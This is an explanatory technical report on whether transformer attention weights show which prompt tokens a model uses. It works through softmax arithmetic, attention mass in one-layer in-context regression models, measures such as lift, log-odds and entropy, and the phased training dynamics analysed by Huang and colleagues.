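# Attention concentration as evidence of which prompt tokens a transformer uses

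## How attention turns a prompt into a prediction

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, describes it as the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

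A transformer's central operation is attention. At each position in the sequence, the network computes a set of weights over the positions available to it and uses them to average information from those positions. Anyone with access to the model can record these weights, which appear to show which tokens the model used. For example, if a model answers a question from ten examples in its prompt, and the last position puts 90% of its weight on two of them, a reader might infer that the model worked from those two. This report examines whether a model does use the prompt tokens that receive most of the attention from the query token (the prompt's final input, whose answer the model must predict).

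### From tokens to attention weights

A transformer receives its input as tokens. In a language model, a token is usually a word or a piece of one; in the regression experiments described later, it is a list of numbers. The model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of fixed length (512 numbers in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues). It also needs information about each token's position, because attention by itself ignores order. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, proves that without this information, shuffling the input tokens only shuffles the outputs in the same way.

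From the vector at each position, three learned matrices produce three more vectors. The query vector belongs to the position that is gathering information. The key vector and the value vector belong to the positions it gathers from. The match between query and key determines how much weight a position gets, and the value vector is what that position then passes on. (Every position has a query vector, whereas a prompt has only one query token.)

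Write $q$ for the query vector, $k_i$ and $v_i$ for the key and value vectors of token $i$, and $d_k$ for the length of the keys. The computation of Vaswani and colleagues then has three steps:

$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i .$$

The number $s_i$ is the attention logit, the raw match score. The middle formula is the softmax, which turns the logits into attention weights $a_i$. The weights are never negative and always sum to 1, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it. The ratio of two weights is $e^{s_i - s_j}$, so the weights depend only on the differences between logits. Language models also apply a mask, which sets the logits of later positions to minus infinity and gives them zero weight.

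For example, suppose the query vector is (2, 0, 0, 0), so $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$, and three prompt tokens have single numbers as their values.

| Prompt token | Key vector | Query · key | Attention logit | Exponential | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 5 | 3.33 |
| 2 | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | −3 | −0.27 |
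| 3 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Sum | | | | 11.11 | 1.000 | | 3.30 |

With equal weights of one third, the output would be 1. The match between the query and token 1 raises it to 3.30. The output cannot exceed 5 or fall below −3, because a weighted average stays within the range of the values it averages.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ spreads the weight more evenly across the tokens. Without it the logits would be 4, 0 and 2, token 1 would take 0.867 of the weight, and the output would be 4.40. Dot products of vectors with many dimensions tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues scaled them down because they suspected that large ones push the softmax into a region where training barely changes its output. Small logits leave the weight spread out. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) works through a case with logits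 0, 0 and 0.707, which yield weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, and describes the result as strong attention to the last token, although the other two tokens together receive half the weight. "Strongly attends" has no agreed threshold, which is one reason to work with the numerical weights.

### Heads, layers and the residual stream

An attention head is a single attention computation with its own query, key and value matrices. A layer runs several heads in parallel (eight in the base model of 2017), so one head can match tokens by content while another always attends to the previous position. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Large models stack many such layers; GPT-3 has 96.

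What connects the layers is the residual stream. Each position carries a vector that starts out as the token's embedding, and every head and every MLP adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers read from it and write to it. Leaving out a normalisation step, the vector at one position after $L$ layers is

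$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\text{heads}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are what the heads and the MLP of each layer wrote. A final matrix converts the last $h_L$ into the prediction, which is a set of next-token probabilities in a language model and a single number in a regression model.

Attention weights are some evidence of which prompt tokens a standard transformer uses, because only the attention heads carry information between positions. The MLPs work on one position at a time. Anything the prompt's examples contribute to the answer at the query token must therefore pass through at least one head with a weight above zero.

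The running sum also limits attention weights as evidence of which tokens the model uses. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026), which presents one of several newer designs that let each layer select among earlier outputs, says that features from much earlier layers are still present in the sum, but a later layer can no longer pick them out individually. By a late layer, the vector at the position of the seventh example may contain much information from other positions, so a head that puts weight there is not necessarily using the seventh example.

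### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning means performing a new task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a prompt that pairs *maison* with *house* and *chat* with *cat*, then gives *chien*, to which the model should answer *dog*. But a language model has already seen plenty of French, so it is hard to tell whether it learned the task from the examples or merely recognised one it already knew.

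Garg and colleagues therefore moved to regression, with prompts of the form

$$(x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_N, y_N, x_{\text{query}}), \qquad y_i = f(x_i).$$

The hidden function $f$ changes from prompt to prompt. The model receives only the pairs and has to output a number close to $f(x_{\text{query}})$.

The training loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are on average. In regression, the error is usually the squared difference between the prediction and the true answer. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect it, then adjusting all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it.

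Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on linear functions of 20-dimensional inputs. Its normalised squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples in the prompt and 0.0006 after 40. Memory cannot explain these low errors, because training included 32 million different functions, and choosing the best of them for each new prompt would still leave an error of about 0.2. The model's answers therefore depend on the prompt, but this result does not show which tokens they depend on, or how.

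Huang, Cheng and Liang (2023), in *In-Context Convergence of Transformers*, cut the set-up down until the attention weights could be followed by hand. Their model has one layer and one head. Each prompt token holds an input and its label together, $(x_i, y_i)$, and the query token holds $x_{\text{query}}$ with a zero where the label would go. A mask stops the query token from attending to itself. The inputs come from a fixed set of $K$ mutually perpendicular unit vectors, which the paper calls features, so in a long prompt the same vector turns up many times. The value matrix stays fixed and passes on only the label, and training adjusts only the matrix that sets the logits. The prediction is then

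$$\hat{y}_{\text{query}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, y_i ,$$

a weighted average of the labels in the prompt.

The table above is a prompt of this kind if its values are labels. If token 1 has the same input vector as the query token, the correct answer is 5, because the hidden function gives equal inputs equal labels. The model returns 3.30, and the error shrinks as weight moves to token 1. In a longer prompt, the error shrinks as weight moves to all the tokens that share the query's vector. Their combined weight is the attention mass on that feature.

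Whether attention to the most similar example can explain a prediction depends on the task. Garg and colleagues drew their inputs from a continuous distribution, so practically no two were alike. The trained transformer did far better there than averaging the labels of the query's nearest neighbours. A head that put all its weight on the most similar example could not account for that performance.

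### What "attention score" refers to

The literature uses "attention score" for two quantities. Elhage and colleagues use it for the raw match before the softmax, as does *transformer lens.components.attention*, a documentation page for TransformerLens, a software library used in interpretability research. The 2026 monograph also reserves "score" for the raw match. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) uses "attention score" for the weight after the softmax, which multiplies what a token passes on. Huang and colleagues do the same and call the raw matches "bilinear attention weights", which is almost exactly the reverse of common usage.

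Confusing the two can lead to substantive errors. *RCStat* (2025), which ranks heads by a statistic computed from attention, found that attribution was less accurate when it chose the top heads from the weights after the softmax than when it chose them from the logits. From here on, "attention logit" means the raw match and "attention weight" means the share after the softmax, whatever terms a given paper uses.

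### Weight, information and effect

People who say a model "used" a prompt token because it attended to that token usually conflate three claims: that attention weight falls on the token, that information moves from the token, and that the token changes the answer.

The distribution of attention weight is a fact about one head in one layer on one prompt. In the table, token 1 receives 0.665 of the weight. Reading these weights requires no interpretation beyond the choice of head.

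An attention weight only scales a token's value vector, which supplies the information that moves. Elhage and colleagues show algebraically that, for a given input to the head, the query and key matrices alone determine the weights, while the value and output matrices alone determine what each unit of weight delivers. Changing token 1's value in the table from 5 to 0 leaves every weight the same, but the output drops from 3.30 to −0.03 because the token with two thirds of the attention now contributes nothing. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scores heads by what they add towards the answer, and proves that this score reduces to one based on attention alone if the head would deliver the same output from every position. There is no obvious reason why trained value matrices would meet that condition.

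To say that a token changed the answer is to say that the prediction would have been different had the token, or the head that reads it, been different. Information can reach the query token and still make no difference, because later layers ignore it or another head supplies the same information. Elhage and colleagues also report hints that some heads and MLP neurons delete what earlier layers wrote. A token with little weight can still matter a great deal. If token 2 had the value −30 instead of −3, its 9% of the weight would lower the output from 3.30 to 0.87. In a deep model, recorded weights are not enough to show whether a token changed the answer. Testing that requires altering the token or the head and running the model again. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention explains what a model does, as Barez and colleagues recount, and it helps to identify which of the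 three claims each position is about.

In the one-layer model of Huang and colleagues, the three are nearly the same. The value is the label, the head's output is the prediction, and no later layer can change it, so the weights and labels together determine the effect of removing any token. Removing token 1 from the table and dividing its weight proportionally between the other two lowers the prediction from 3.30 to −0.08.

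## Measuring the attention a query gives to tokens that share a feature

A prompt may contain the same input many times, and a head can divide its attention among the copies. The sum of the attention weights on the copies, rather than any single weight, then measures how much of the prediction comes from that input. The one-layer model of Huang and colleagues is simple enough that we can derive exactly how these sums determine the prediction and its expected error.

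### Attention mass, the prediction and the error

Every input in a prompt, including the query, is drawn independently from the model's $K$ perpendicular unit vectors $v_1, \ldots, v_K$, with probability $p_k$ of drawing $v_k$. Each prompt has its own weight vector $w$, and the label of input $x_i$ is the dot product $y_i = \langle w, x_i \rangle$. The entries of $w$ are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. The labels of different features are therefore uncorrelated, so including examples of $v_1$ in an average of labels does not help predict the label of $v_2$.

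The fixed value matrix passes on only the labels. A single matrix replaces the separate query and key matrices, and its only non-zero block, $Q$, compares inputs with inputs. The attention logit of token $i$ is $x_i^\top Q\, x_{\text{query}}$ (with the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ absorbed into $Q$), so the labels do not affect it. Huang and colleagues calculate that, for long enough prompts, fixing the matrices in this form adds at most an error that vanishes exponentially as $K$ grows.

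The attention weight of one token and the attention mass on one feature are

$$\text{attn}_i = \frac{e^{x_i^\top Q x_{\text{query}}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{x_j^\top Q x_{\text{query}}}}, \qquad \text{Attn}_k = \sum_{i:\, x_i = v_k} \text{attn}_i .$$

All tokens with feature $v_k$ carry the same label, $\langle w, v_k \rangle$, so that label factors out of their part of the weighted average:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{query}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{attn}_i\, y_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{Attn}_k \langle w, v_k \rangle .$$

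How the head divides the mass among copies of the same input makes no difference to the prediction.

Now suppose the query is $v_k$, so the correct answer is $\langle w, v_k \rangle$. The error is $\langle w, u \rangle$, where $u = \sum_m \text{Attn}_m v_m - v_k$. The attention weights depend on the inputs and not on $w$, so $u$ stays the same as $w$ varies, and identity covariance means that $\mathbb{E}[ww^\top]$ is the identity matrix. The expected squared error is therefore

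$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle w, u \rangle^2 = u^\top\, \mathbb{E}[ww^\top]\, u = \lVert u \rVert^2 = (1 - \text{Attn}_k)^2 + \sum_{m \neq k} \text{Attn}_m^2 .$$

The last step holds because the features are perpendicular. The training loss is half this quantity, averaged over prompts. The first term comes from giving the correct label too little weight, and the others come from mixing in the labels of other features.

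The total error depends largely on $M$, the attention mass the query gives to tokens that share its feature. The error is smallest when the remaining $1 - M$ is divided evenly over the other $K-1$ features and largest when it all falls on one of them, so it lies between $\frac{K}{K-1}(1-M)^2$ and $2(1-M)^2$. With three features and $M = 0.95$, that is between 0.00375 and 0.005, while a model that always answered 0 would have an error of 1. If the prompt contains no token with the query's feature, $M$ is 0 regardless of the logits, and the error is at least $\frac{K}{K-1}$.

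The link is weaker in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, where the model has a feedforward network after the head, so the mass no longer determines the prediction exactly. They also average the mass over prompts. If half the prompts have a mass of 1 and the other half 0.9, the average is 0.95, but the average of $(1-M)^2$ is 0.005, twice what a mass of 0.95 on every prompt would give.

### Correcting for token counts

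Attention mass grows with the number of tokens in the group as well as with their logits. Let $n_m$ be the number of prompt tokens with feature $v_m$, $A$ the logit of the tokens that match a query $v_k$, and $B_m$ the logit of tokens with another feature. Then

$$\text{Attn}_k = \frac{n_k e^{A}}{n_k e^{A} + \sum_{m \neq k} n_m e^{B_m}} .$$

*Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model but assumes equal counts, which cancel. The counts do not cancel in one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, where prompts have 60 tokens and the three features have probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The expected counts are 48, 6 and 6. If all logits are equal, every token gets 1/60 of the attention, so the features get attention masses of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on average. A query with the common feature therefore gives that feature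 an average mass of 0.8 before the model has learned anything. For a query with a rare feature, the expected squared error is 1.46, worse than always answering 0, because the output is mostly the label of the common feature.

If all the off-target logits equal a single value $B$, the odds of the mass take a simple form:

$$\frac{\text{Attn}_k}{1 - \text{Attn}_k} = \frac{n_k}{N - n_k}\, e^{A - B} .$$

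A mass of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. The common feature starts at odds of 48 to 12, or 4 to 1, so reaching 19 to 1 requires a further factor of 4.75, which is a logit advantage $A - B$ of about 1.56. A rare feature starts at 6 to 54, or 1 to 9, so reaching the same odds requires a factor of 171, which is an advantage of about 5.14.

There are two obvious ways to correct for the counts. Lift divides the mass by the feature's share of the tokens, $n_k/N$. The log-odds ratio subtracts the log-odds of that share from the log-odds of the mass:

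$$\ln\frac{\text{Attn}_k}{1-\text{Attn}_k} - \ln\frac{n_k}{N-n_k} .$$

When the off-target logits are equal, this is exactly $A - B$.

| Query's feature | Logit advantage | Mass | Lift | Log-odds ratio | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common (48 tokens) | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Rare (6 tokens) | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.46 |
| Common | 1.56 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 1.56 | 0.0038 |
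| Rare | 1.56 | 0.35 | 3.45 | 1.56 | 0.77 |
| Common | 5.14 | 0.9985 | 1.25 | 5.14 | 0.000003 |
| Rare | 5.14 | 0.95 | 9.50 | 5.14 | 0.0045 |

Lift cannot exceed $N/n_k$, which is 1.25 for the common feature and 10 for a rare one, so it is a poor way to compare features that differ in frequency. The log-odds ratio has no upper limit and depends only on the logits, but it does not predict accuracy well. When the log-odds ratio is 1.56, the model is almost perfect on the common feature but hardly better than always answering 0 on a rare one. Raw mass is the right measure of what enters the prediction, and the log-odds ratio is the right measure of how strongly the head favours matching tokens.

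When off-target logits are unequal, the log-odds ratio can be large even if another feature's logit is close to the target's. Suppose the query has a rare feature, its matching tokens have logit 3, the 48 common tokens have logit −1, and the 6 tokens with the other rare feature have logit 2. The log-odds ratio is 2.86, although the matching tokens' logit is only 1 higher than that of the tokens with the other rare feature, which get 24% of the attention. Comparing features two at a time avoids this problem, since $\ln(\text{Attn}_k/\text{Attn}_m) - \ln(n_k/n_m)$ equals $A - B_m$ whatever the other logits are.

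*When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applies both kinds of correction to trained models that combine text with images, video, audio or other data. Its Attention Efficiency Index is the lift of the text tokens. Its Modality Dominance Index divides the average attention per text token by the average per non-text token, which for one set of attention weights is the exponential of the log-odds ratio. In the last two layers of VideoLLaMA3-7B, video tokens received 50.9% of the attention, but the dominance index was 157.53 in favour of text because text made up less than 1% of the tokens.

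A replication experiment by Wu and colleagues shows that this correction is less exact in a deep model. They repeated the non-text tokens five and ten times without adding any content. In the one-layer model, the copies would have the same logits as the originals, so the dominance index would not change. In GraphGPT-7B, a model for graph data, it rose from 0.20 to 0.69 and then 1.35, so a preference for graph tokens became a preference for text. If the total attention mass on each kind of token had stayed constant, the index would have reached 1.0 and 2.0. The trained model falls between these two cases, perhaps because the extra tokens also change the vectors that later layers compare. Wu and colleagues also average over heads and layers before computing the ratio, so it does not measure the logit advantage of any particular head.

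They call both indices diagnostic rather than causal, and one of their results supports this. They sorted image questions by how strongly LLaVA-1.5-7B favoured text tokens. In the fifth of questions where it favoured them most, removing the image cut accuracy from 30% to 10%. In the fifth where it favoured them least, removing the image raised accuracy from 15% to 20%.

### Entropy and the largest weight

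Other descriptions of attention as concentrated do not involve a group of tokens at all. One is the largest single weight. Another is entropy, $-\sum_i \text{attn}_i \ln \text{attn}_i$, which is 0 when one token takes everything and $\ln 60 \approx 4.09$ when 60 tokens share the attention equally. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) even uses "attention concentration" as its name for what entropy measures. Neither number tracks attention mass. Using the same counts of 48, 6 and 6, and dividing each share of attention evenly within the tokens named:

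| Query's feature | Where the attention goes | Mass on query's feature | Largest weight | Entropy | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.95 on the 6 matching tokens | 0.95 | 0.158 | 2.10 | 0.0045 |
| Common | 0.95 on the 48 matching tokens | 0.95 | 0.020 | 4.00 | 0.0038 |
| Rare | 0.95 on one token with the common feature | 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.97 |

The most accurate pattern has nearly as much entropy as uniform attention, while the pattern with the lowest entropy makes the model nearly as wrong as it can be. Entropy is the sum of the entropy of the masses on the features and the average entropy within each feature's tokens, weighted by mass. For the rare feature with a mass of 0.95, the first term is 0.22 and the second is 1.88, so most of the entropy comes from dividing attention among identical tokens, which doesn't affect the prediction. Entropy also doesn't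 depend on which token is correct, so concentrating attention on the wrong token lowers it as much as concentrating it on the right one.

How attention is divided among the copies matters once the labels are noisy, a case that Deng and colleagues treat in an extension of their analysis. If each label carries independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error grows by $\sigma^2 \sum_i \text{attn}_i^2$. A mass of 0.95 shared equally by six tokens adds about $0.15\sigma^2$, whereas nearly the same mass on one of them adds about $0.90\sigma^2$. Spreading the attention therefore reduces the error in this case, and a measurement of the total mass alone would miss the difference.

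Dispersed attention is also ambiguous in language. The 2017 translation study found higher attention entropy for verbs than for nouns. It allows that attention may be dispersed either because the model has not located the relevant source word or because several source words are relevant. Measuring the attention mass on the relevant words could distinguish these cases, provided that someone can identify those words.

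A threshold on individual weights has the same problem as the largest weight. *BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani et al., 2020) studied models trained on protein sequences and counted only attention weights above 0.3. In one head, 64% of these large weights fell on sites of chemical modification, 80 times those sites' 0.8% share of positions. The paper tested such proportions against the background frequency and against a copy of the model with shuffled attention weights, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But if six matching tokens evenly share a mass of 0.95, each has a weight of 0.158, and a threshold of 0.3 would exclude them all. At most three weights from any one position can exceed 0.3, so the method suits heads that attend to only a few tokens.

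### Choosing the groups

The features come with the data in the one-layer model, but in a trained language model the analyst has to choose them, and the result depends on the choice. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, grouped tokens by part of speech and measured the share of attention that each group received in GPT-2 small. Nouns received 43% in one head, compared with an average of 21% across all heads. Both figures are shares of the attention left after excluding the first token of each sentence, which received 57% of attention on average.

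*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) treats each example in the prompt as a group and uses the mean attention weight per token instead of the sum, so that longer examples don't get higher values just for having more tokens. Each example has a score, and the correlation between score and attention was 0.31 in Llama3-8B, with a peak of 0.54 in layer 25 of 32. The average includes all heads, so it doesn't show whether a few heads strongly favour high-scoring examples or many favour them weakly.

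Groups can also overlap. The protein head with 64% of its large weights on modification sites also had 49% of them on binding sites. These add up to more than 100%, so some positions must belong to both groups, and the percentages alone do not show which property, if either, the head responds to.

Vig and Belinkov found a clearer case of the same problem. They measured how much attention connects words that stand in a grammatical dependency, such as a verb and its subject. The head with the highest score, 0.42, attends to the previous token. In their corpus, 42% of neighbouring word pairs are in a dependency, so position explains the whole score. Dependencies are much more common at short range, so the baseline has to come from pairs at the same distance. A baseline from all pairs of words would not have revealed the effect of position.

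If the features are correlated, misplaced attention can add less or more error to the prediction. For linear labels, the expected squared error is still $\lVert \sum_m \text{Attn}_m v_m - v_k \rVert^2$, but it is no longer a sum of separate squared terms. If two unit vectors each receive half the attention, the error is 0.5 when they are perpendicular and 0.05 when the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9. The prediction can therefore be good even when tokens that share the query's feature receive only half the attention, if the competing tokens are near-duplicates of the query.

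Li, Duan and Liang (2025), in *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, drop the requirement of perpendicular features and allow a broad class of nonlinear functions $f$. The prediction is still a sum over features, $\sum_k \text{Attn}_k f(v_k)$. The expected squared error becomes $(1 - \text{Attn}_k)^2$ times a factor of order at most $L^2\Delta^2$, where $L$ limits how steeply $f$ can change and $\Delta$ is the typical distance between features. The same attention mass can therefore correspond to very different errors on different tasks. Li and colleagues also allow small perturbations of each input, but their analysis treats a perturbed input as equal to its feature. Without that simplification, labels within a group differ, and the mass no longer gives the group's contribution. With continuous inputs, such as those of Garg and colleagues, practically every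 group of exactly matching tokens has only one member, and the mass on "similar" tokens depends on the radius the analyst chooses.

Attention can also fail to concentrate when the prompt contains exact copies of the query. Deng and colleagues trained on one set of features and tested on another set of perpendicular vectors that spans the same space. When the query is a test vector that points in the average direction of the training features, every test feature gets an attention mass of $1/K$, including the one that matches the query. Training on balanced features lowers the logits of mismatched pairs by as much in total as it raises the logit of the matching pair, so these changes cancel for a query that mixes all the training features equally, and all logits are zero.

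When the features are unknown, the head's own parameters may suggest candidates. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) proposes that features align with the singular vectors of a head's query-key matrix, which are pairs of directions ranked by the size of the logit they produce. But in the balanced one-layer model, the singular vectors would not identify the individual features $v_1, \ldots, v_K$. The formula of Deng and colleagues implies that the trained $Q$ acts with equal strength on $K-1$ perpendicular directions and not at all on the average direction. Any rotation of those $K-1$ directions gives an equally valid set of singular vectors, so they identify only the space the features span, apart from its average direction.

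## How the attention mass moves during training

Before training, all the logits in the one-layer model are zero, so the attention mass on a feature is its share of the prompt tokens. Gradient descent then changes the logits, and the attention masses determine the size and direction of each change.

### The update equations

For a query $v_k$, Huang and colleagues track two kinds of logit:

$$A_k = v_k^\top Q v_k, \qquad B_{k,n} = v_n^\top Q v_k \quad (n \neq k).$$

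These are the matching and off-target logits $A$ and $B_n$ from before, now labelled with the query's feature as well. One step of gradient descent adds $\eta\alpha_k$ to $A_k$ and $\eta\beta_{k,n}$ to $B_{k,n}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and

$$\alpha_k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{x_{\text{query}} = v_k\}\, \text{Attn}_k \Big((1-\text{Attn}_k)^2 + \sum_{m \neq k}\text{Attn}_m^2\Big)\Big],$$

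$$\beta_{k,n} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{x_{\text{query}} = v_k\}\, \text{Attn}_n \Big(\sum_{m \neq k}\text{Attn}_m^2 - \text{Attn}_n - \text{Attn}_k(1-\text{Attn}_k)\Big)\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the query is $v_k$ and 0 otherwise, so a query's logits move only on prompts that end with it. Few prompts end with a rare query, so its logits move slowly. The next factor is the attention mass on the tokens whose logit is changing. When that mass is small, the tokens contribute little to the prediction, and a small change in their logit hardly affects the loss.

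In $\alpha_k$, the large bracket is the expected squared error for a query $v_k$, which is never negative, so $A_k$ never falls. The bracket in $\beta_{k,n}$ can have either sign because raising $B_{k,n}$ affects the error in both directions. It increases the error by adding more of the wrong label $\langle w, v_n\rangle$ (the term $-\text{Attn}_n$) and by taking weight from the correct label (the term $-\text{Attn}_k(1-\text{Attn}_k)$), but it reduces the error by diluting the wrong labels already in the prediction (the positive sum).

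Both formulas come from a single expression. Before it is averaged over the hidden function, the update to the logit of $v_n$ is $\text{Attn}_n\,(y_n - \hat{y})(y_k - \hat{y})$, where $y_n$ is the label of $v_n$ and $y_k$ is the correct label. Raising that logit pulls the prediction $\hat{y}$ towards $y_n$, which helps if $y_n$ lies on the same side of $\hat{y}$ as $y_k$. Since $\hat{y}$ is the attention-weighted average of the labels, $\sum_n \text{Attn}_n (y_n - \hat{y}) = 0$, so the updates for any one query sum to zero.

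### The first step, and the steps after it

Take the feature probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 again, with the counts at their expected values, and a query with the rare feature $v_2$. The masses start at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and one prompt in ten has this query. The updates, before multiplying by the learning rate, are

$$\begin{aligned}
A_2:&\quad 0.1 \times 0.1 \times (0.81 + 0.65) = +0.0146,\\
B_{2,1}:&\quad 0.1 \times 0.8 \times (0.65 - 0.80 - 0.09) = -0.0192,\\
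B_{2,3}:&\quad 0.1 \times 0.1 \times (0.65 - 0.10 - 0.09) = +0.0046.
\end{aligned}$$

The largest change is the fall in the logit of the common feature. The logit of $v_3$ rises, although $v_3$ is just as wrong an answer as $v_1$. This happens because four fifths of the prediction is the label of $v_1$, so moving some of that weight to $v_3$ removes more error than it adds.

This does not happen with balanced features. If $K = 3$ and every feature has probability 1/3, the first update is $+0.074$ for $A_k$ and $-0.037$ for each of the two off-target logits. With equal counts, every off-target logit falls throughout training.

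Repeating the unbalanced update in small steps, with the counts held at their expected values, gives the path below.

| Steps × learning rate | Mass on $v_1$, query $v_2$ | Mass on $v_2$, query $v_2$ | Mass on $v_3$, query $v_2$ | Expected squared error, query $v_2$ | Expected squared error, query $v_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.46 | 0.060 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 1.14 | 0.019 |
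| 40 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.011 |
| 60 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.008 |

$B_{2,1}$ falls faster than $A_2$ rises until steps × learning rate reaches about 30, after which $A_2$ changes faster. The mass on the irrelevant feature $v_3$ rises at first and falls later, so a temporary increase in attention to the wrong tokens can be part of learning to attend to the right ones. Averaging over all queries would hide much of this. When steps × learning rate is 40, the mass on a query's own feature averages 0.80 because most queries have the common feature, but it is only 0.34 for a query with a rare feature.

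### Balanced features: two phases

When all features are equally common and the counts are equal, the state for each query reduces to one number, the attention mass $M$ on the query's own feature. The update for $A_k$ becomes $M(1-M)^2/(K-1)$. It is small when $M$ is near 0, because the matching tokens then hardly affect the prediction, and when $M$ is near 1, because there is little error left to correct. It is largest at $M = 1/3$. $M$ starts at $1/K$, which is below $1/3$ when there are many features, so learning speeds up and then slows down.

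Huang and colleagues divide training accordingly. (In what follows, $O(\cdot)$ means "at most of this order", ignoring constant factors, and logarithms are natural.) In the first phase $A_k$ climbs from 0 to $\log K$, which lifts the mass from about $1/K$ to a level that no longer shrinks as $K$ grows. This takes $O(K^2 \log K/\eta)$ iterations. One factor of $K$ comes from the rarity of each query and the other from the small initial mass. In the second phase the remaining mass moves over until the loss is within $\epsilon$ of its minimum, after a further

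$$O\!\left(\frac{K \log(K\epsilon^{-1/2})}{\eta\,\epsilon}\right)$$

iterations. Integrating the update for equal counts and large $K$ gives about $K^2/\eta$ for the first phase and $K/(2\eta\epsilon)$ for reaching $(1-M)^2 = \epsilon$ in the second, so the bounds are loose only by logarithms. The late phase is slow. Going from a mass of 0.90 to 0.99 takes about a hundred times as many steps as the second phase needs to reach 0.90.

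Their first concentration theorem adds up the two phases. Suppose that every $p_k$ is of order $1/K$, the prompt length $N$ is at least a large polynomial in $K$ (the proofs need at least order $K^3$), and $\epsilon$ is not extremely small compared with $K$. Training starts from $Q = 0$ and follows the gradient of the expected loss over all possible prompts. Then, within the total number of iterations above, the loss comes within $\epsilon$ of its minimum, and a query $v_k$ satisfies

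$$(1 - \text{Attn}_k)^2 \le O(\epsilon)$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-\Omega(\text{poly}(K))}$ over the inputs in the prompt, where the exponent grows at least as fast as a polynomial in $K$. The minimum loss is not exactly zero, since a prompt sometimes contains no token with the query's feature, but it is exponentially small in $K$.

Because the labels do not affect the attention masses, the theorem also applies to new hidden functions, but not to new inputs such as the test vectors of Deng and colleagues.

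### Rare features: four phases

The second theorem covers prompts in which one feature, $v_1$, has a constant share of the tokens and every other feature has a share of order $1/K$. When the query is $v_1$, substantial attention mass is on $v_1$ tokens from the start, and training begins in the slow final phase. The error for this query comes within $\epsilon$ of its minimum in at most $O(\log(\epsilon^{-1/2})/(\eta\epsilon))$ iterations. When the query is one of the rarer features, training goes through four phases.

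| Phase | Main change | State at the end | Iterations, at most of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $B_{k,1}$ falls | $B_{k,1} \le -0.49\log K$ | $K^{1.98}\log K/\eta$ |
| II | The rise of $A_k$ overtakes the fall of $B_{k,1}$ | $A_k \ge 0.5\log K$; $B_{k,1}$ between $-0.51\log K$ and $-0.49\log K$ | $K^2\log K/\eta$ |
| III | $A_k$ rises rapidly | $A_k \ge \log K$ | $K^{1.5}\log K/\eta$ |
| IV | The remaining mass moves to $v_k$ | $(1-\text{Attn}_k)^2$ of order $\epsilon$ | $K\log(K\epsilon^{-1/2})/(\eta\epsilon)$ |

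The turning point of $-0.5\log K$ is where $A_k$ starts to rise faster than $B_{k,1}$ falls. Early in training, $B_{k,1}$ falls at a rate of about $p_k\,\text{Attn}_1^2$, while $A_k$ rises at about $p_k\,\text{Attn}_k$, which is $p_k/K$. These rates are equal when $\text{Attn}_1$ is about $K^{-1/2}$, and since $\text{Attn}_1$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{B_{k,1}}$, this happens at $B_{k,1} = -0.5\log K$. After that, the common feature has too little attention mass for $B_{k,1}$ to fall much further. $A_k$ keeps rising, and once it reaches $0.5\log K$, the mass on $v_k$ is about $K^{-1/2}$ instead of $1/K$, so $A_k$ grows faster.

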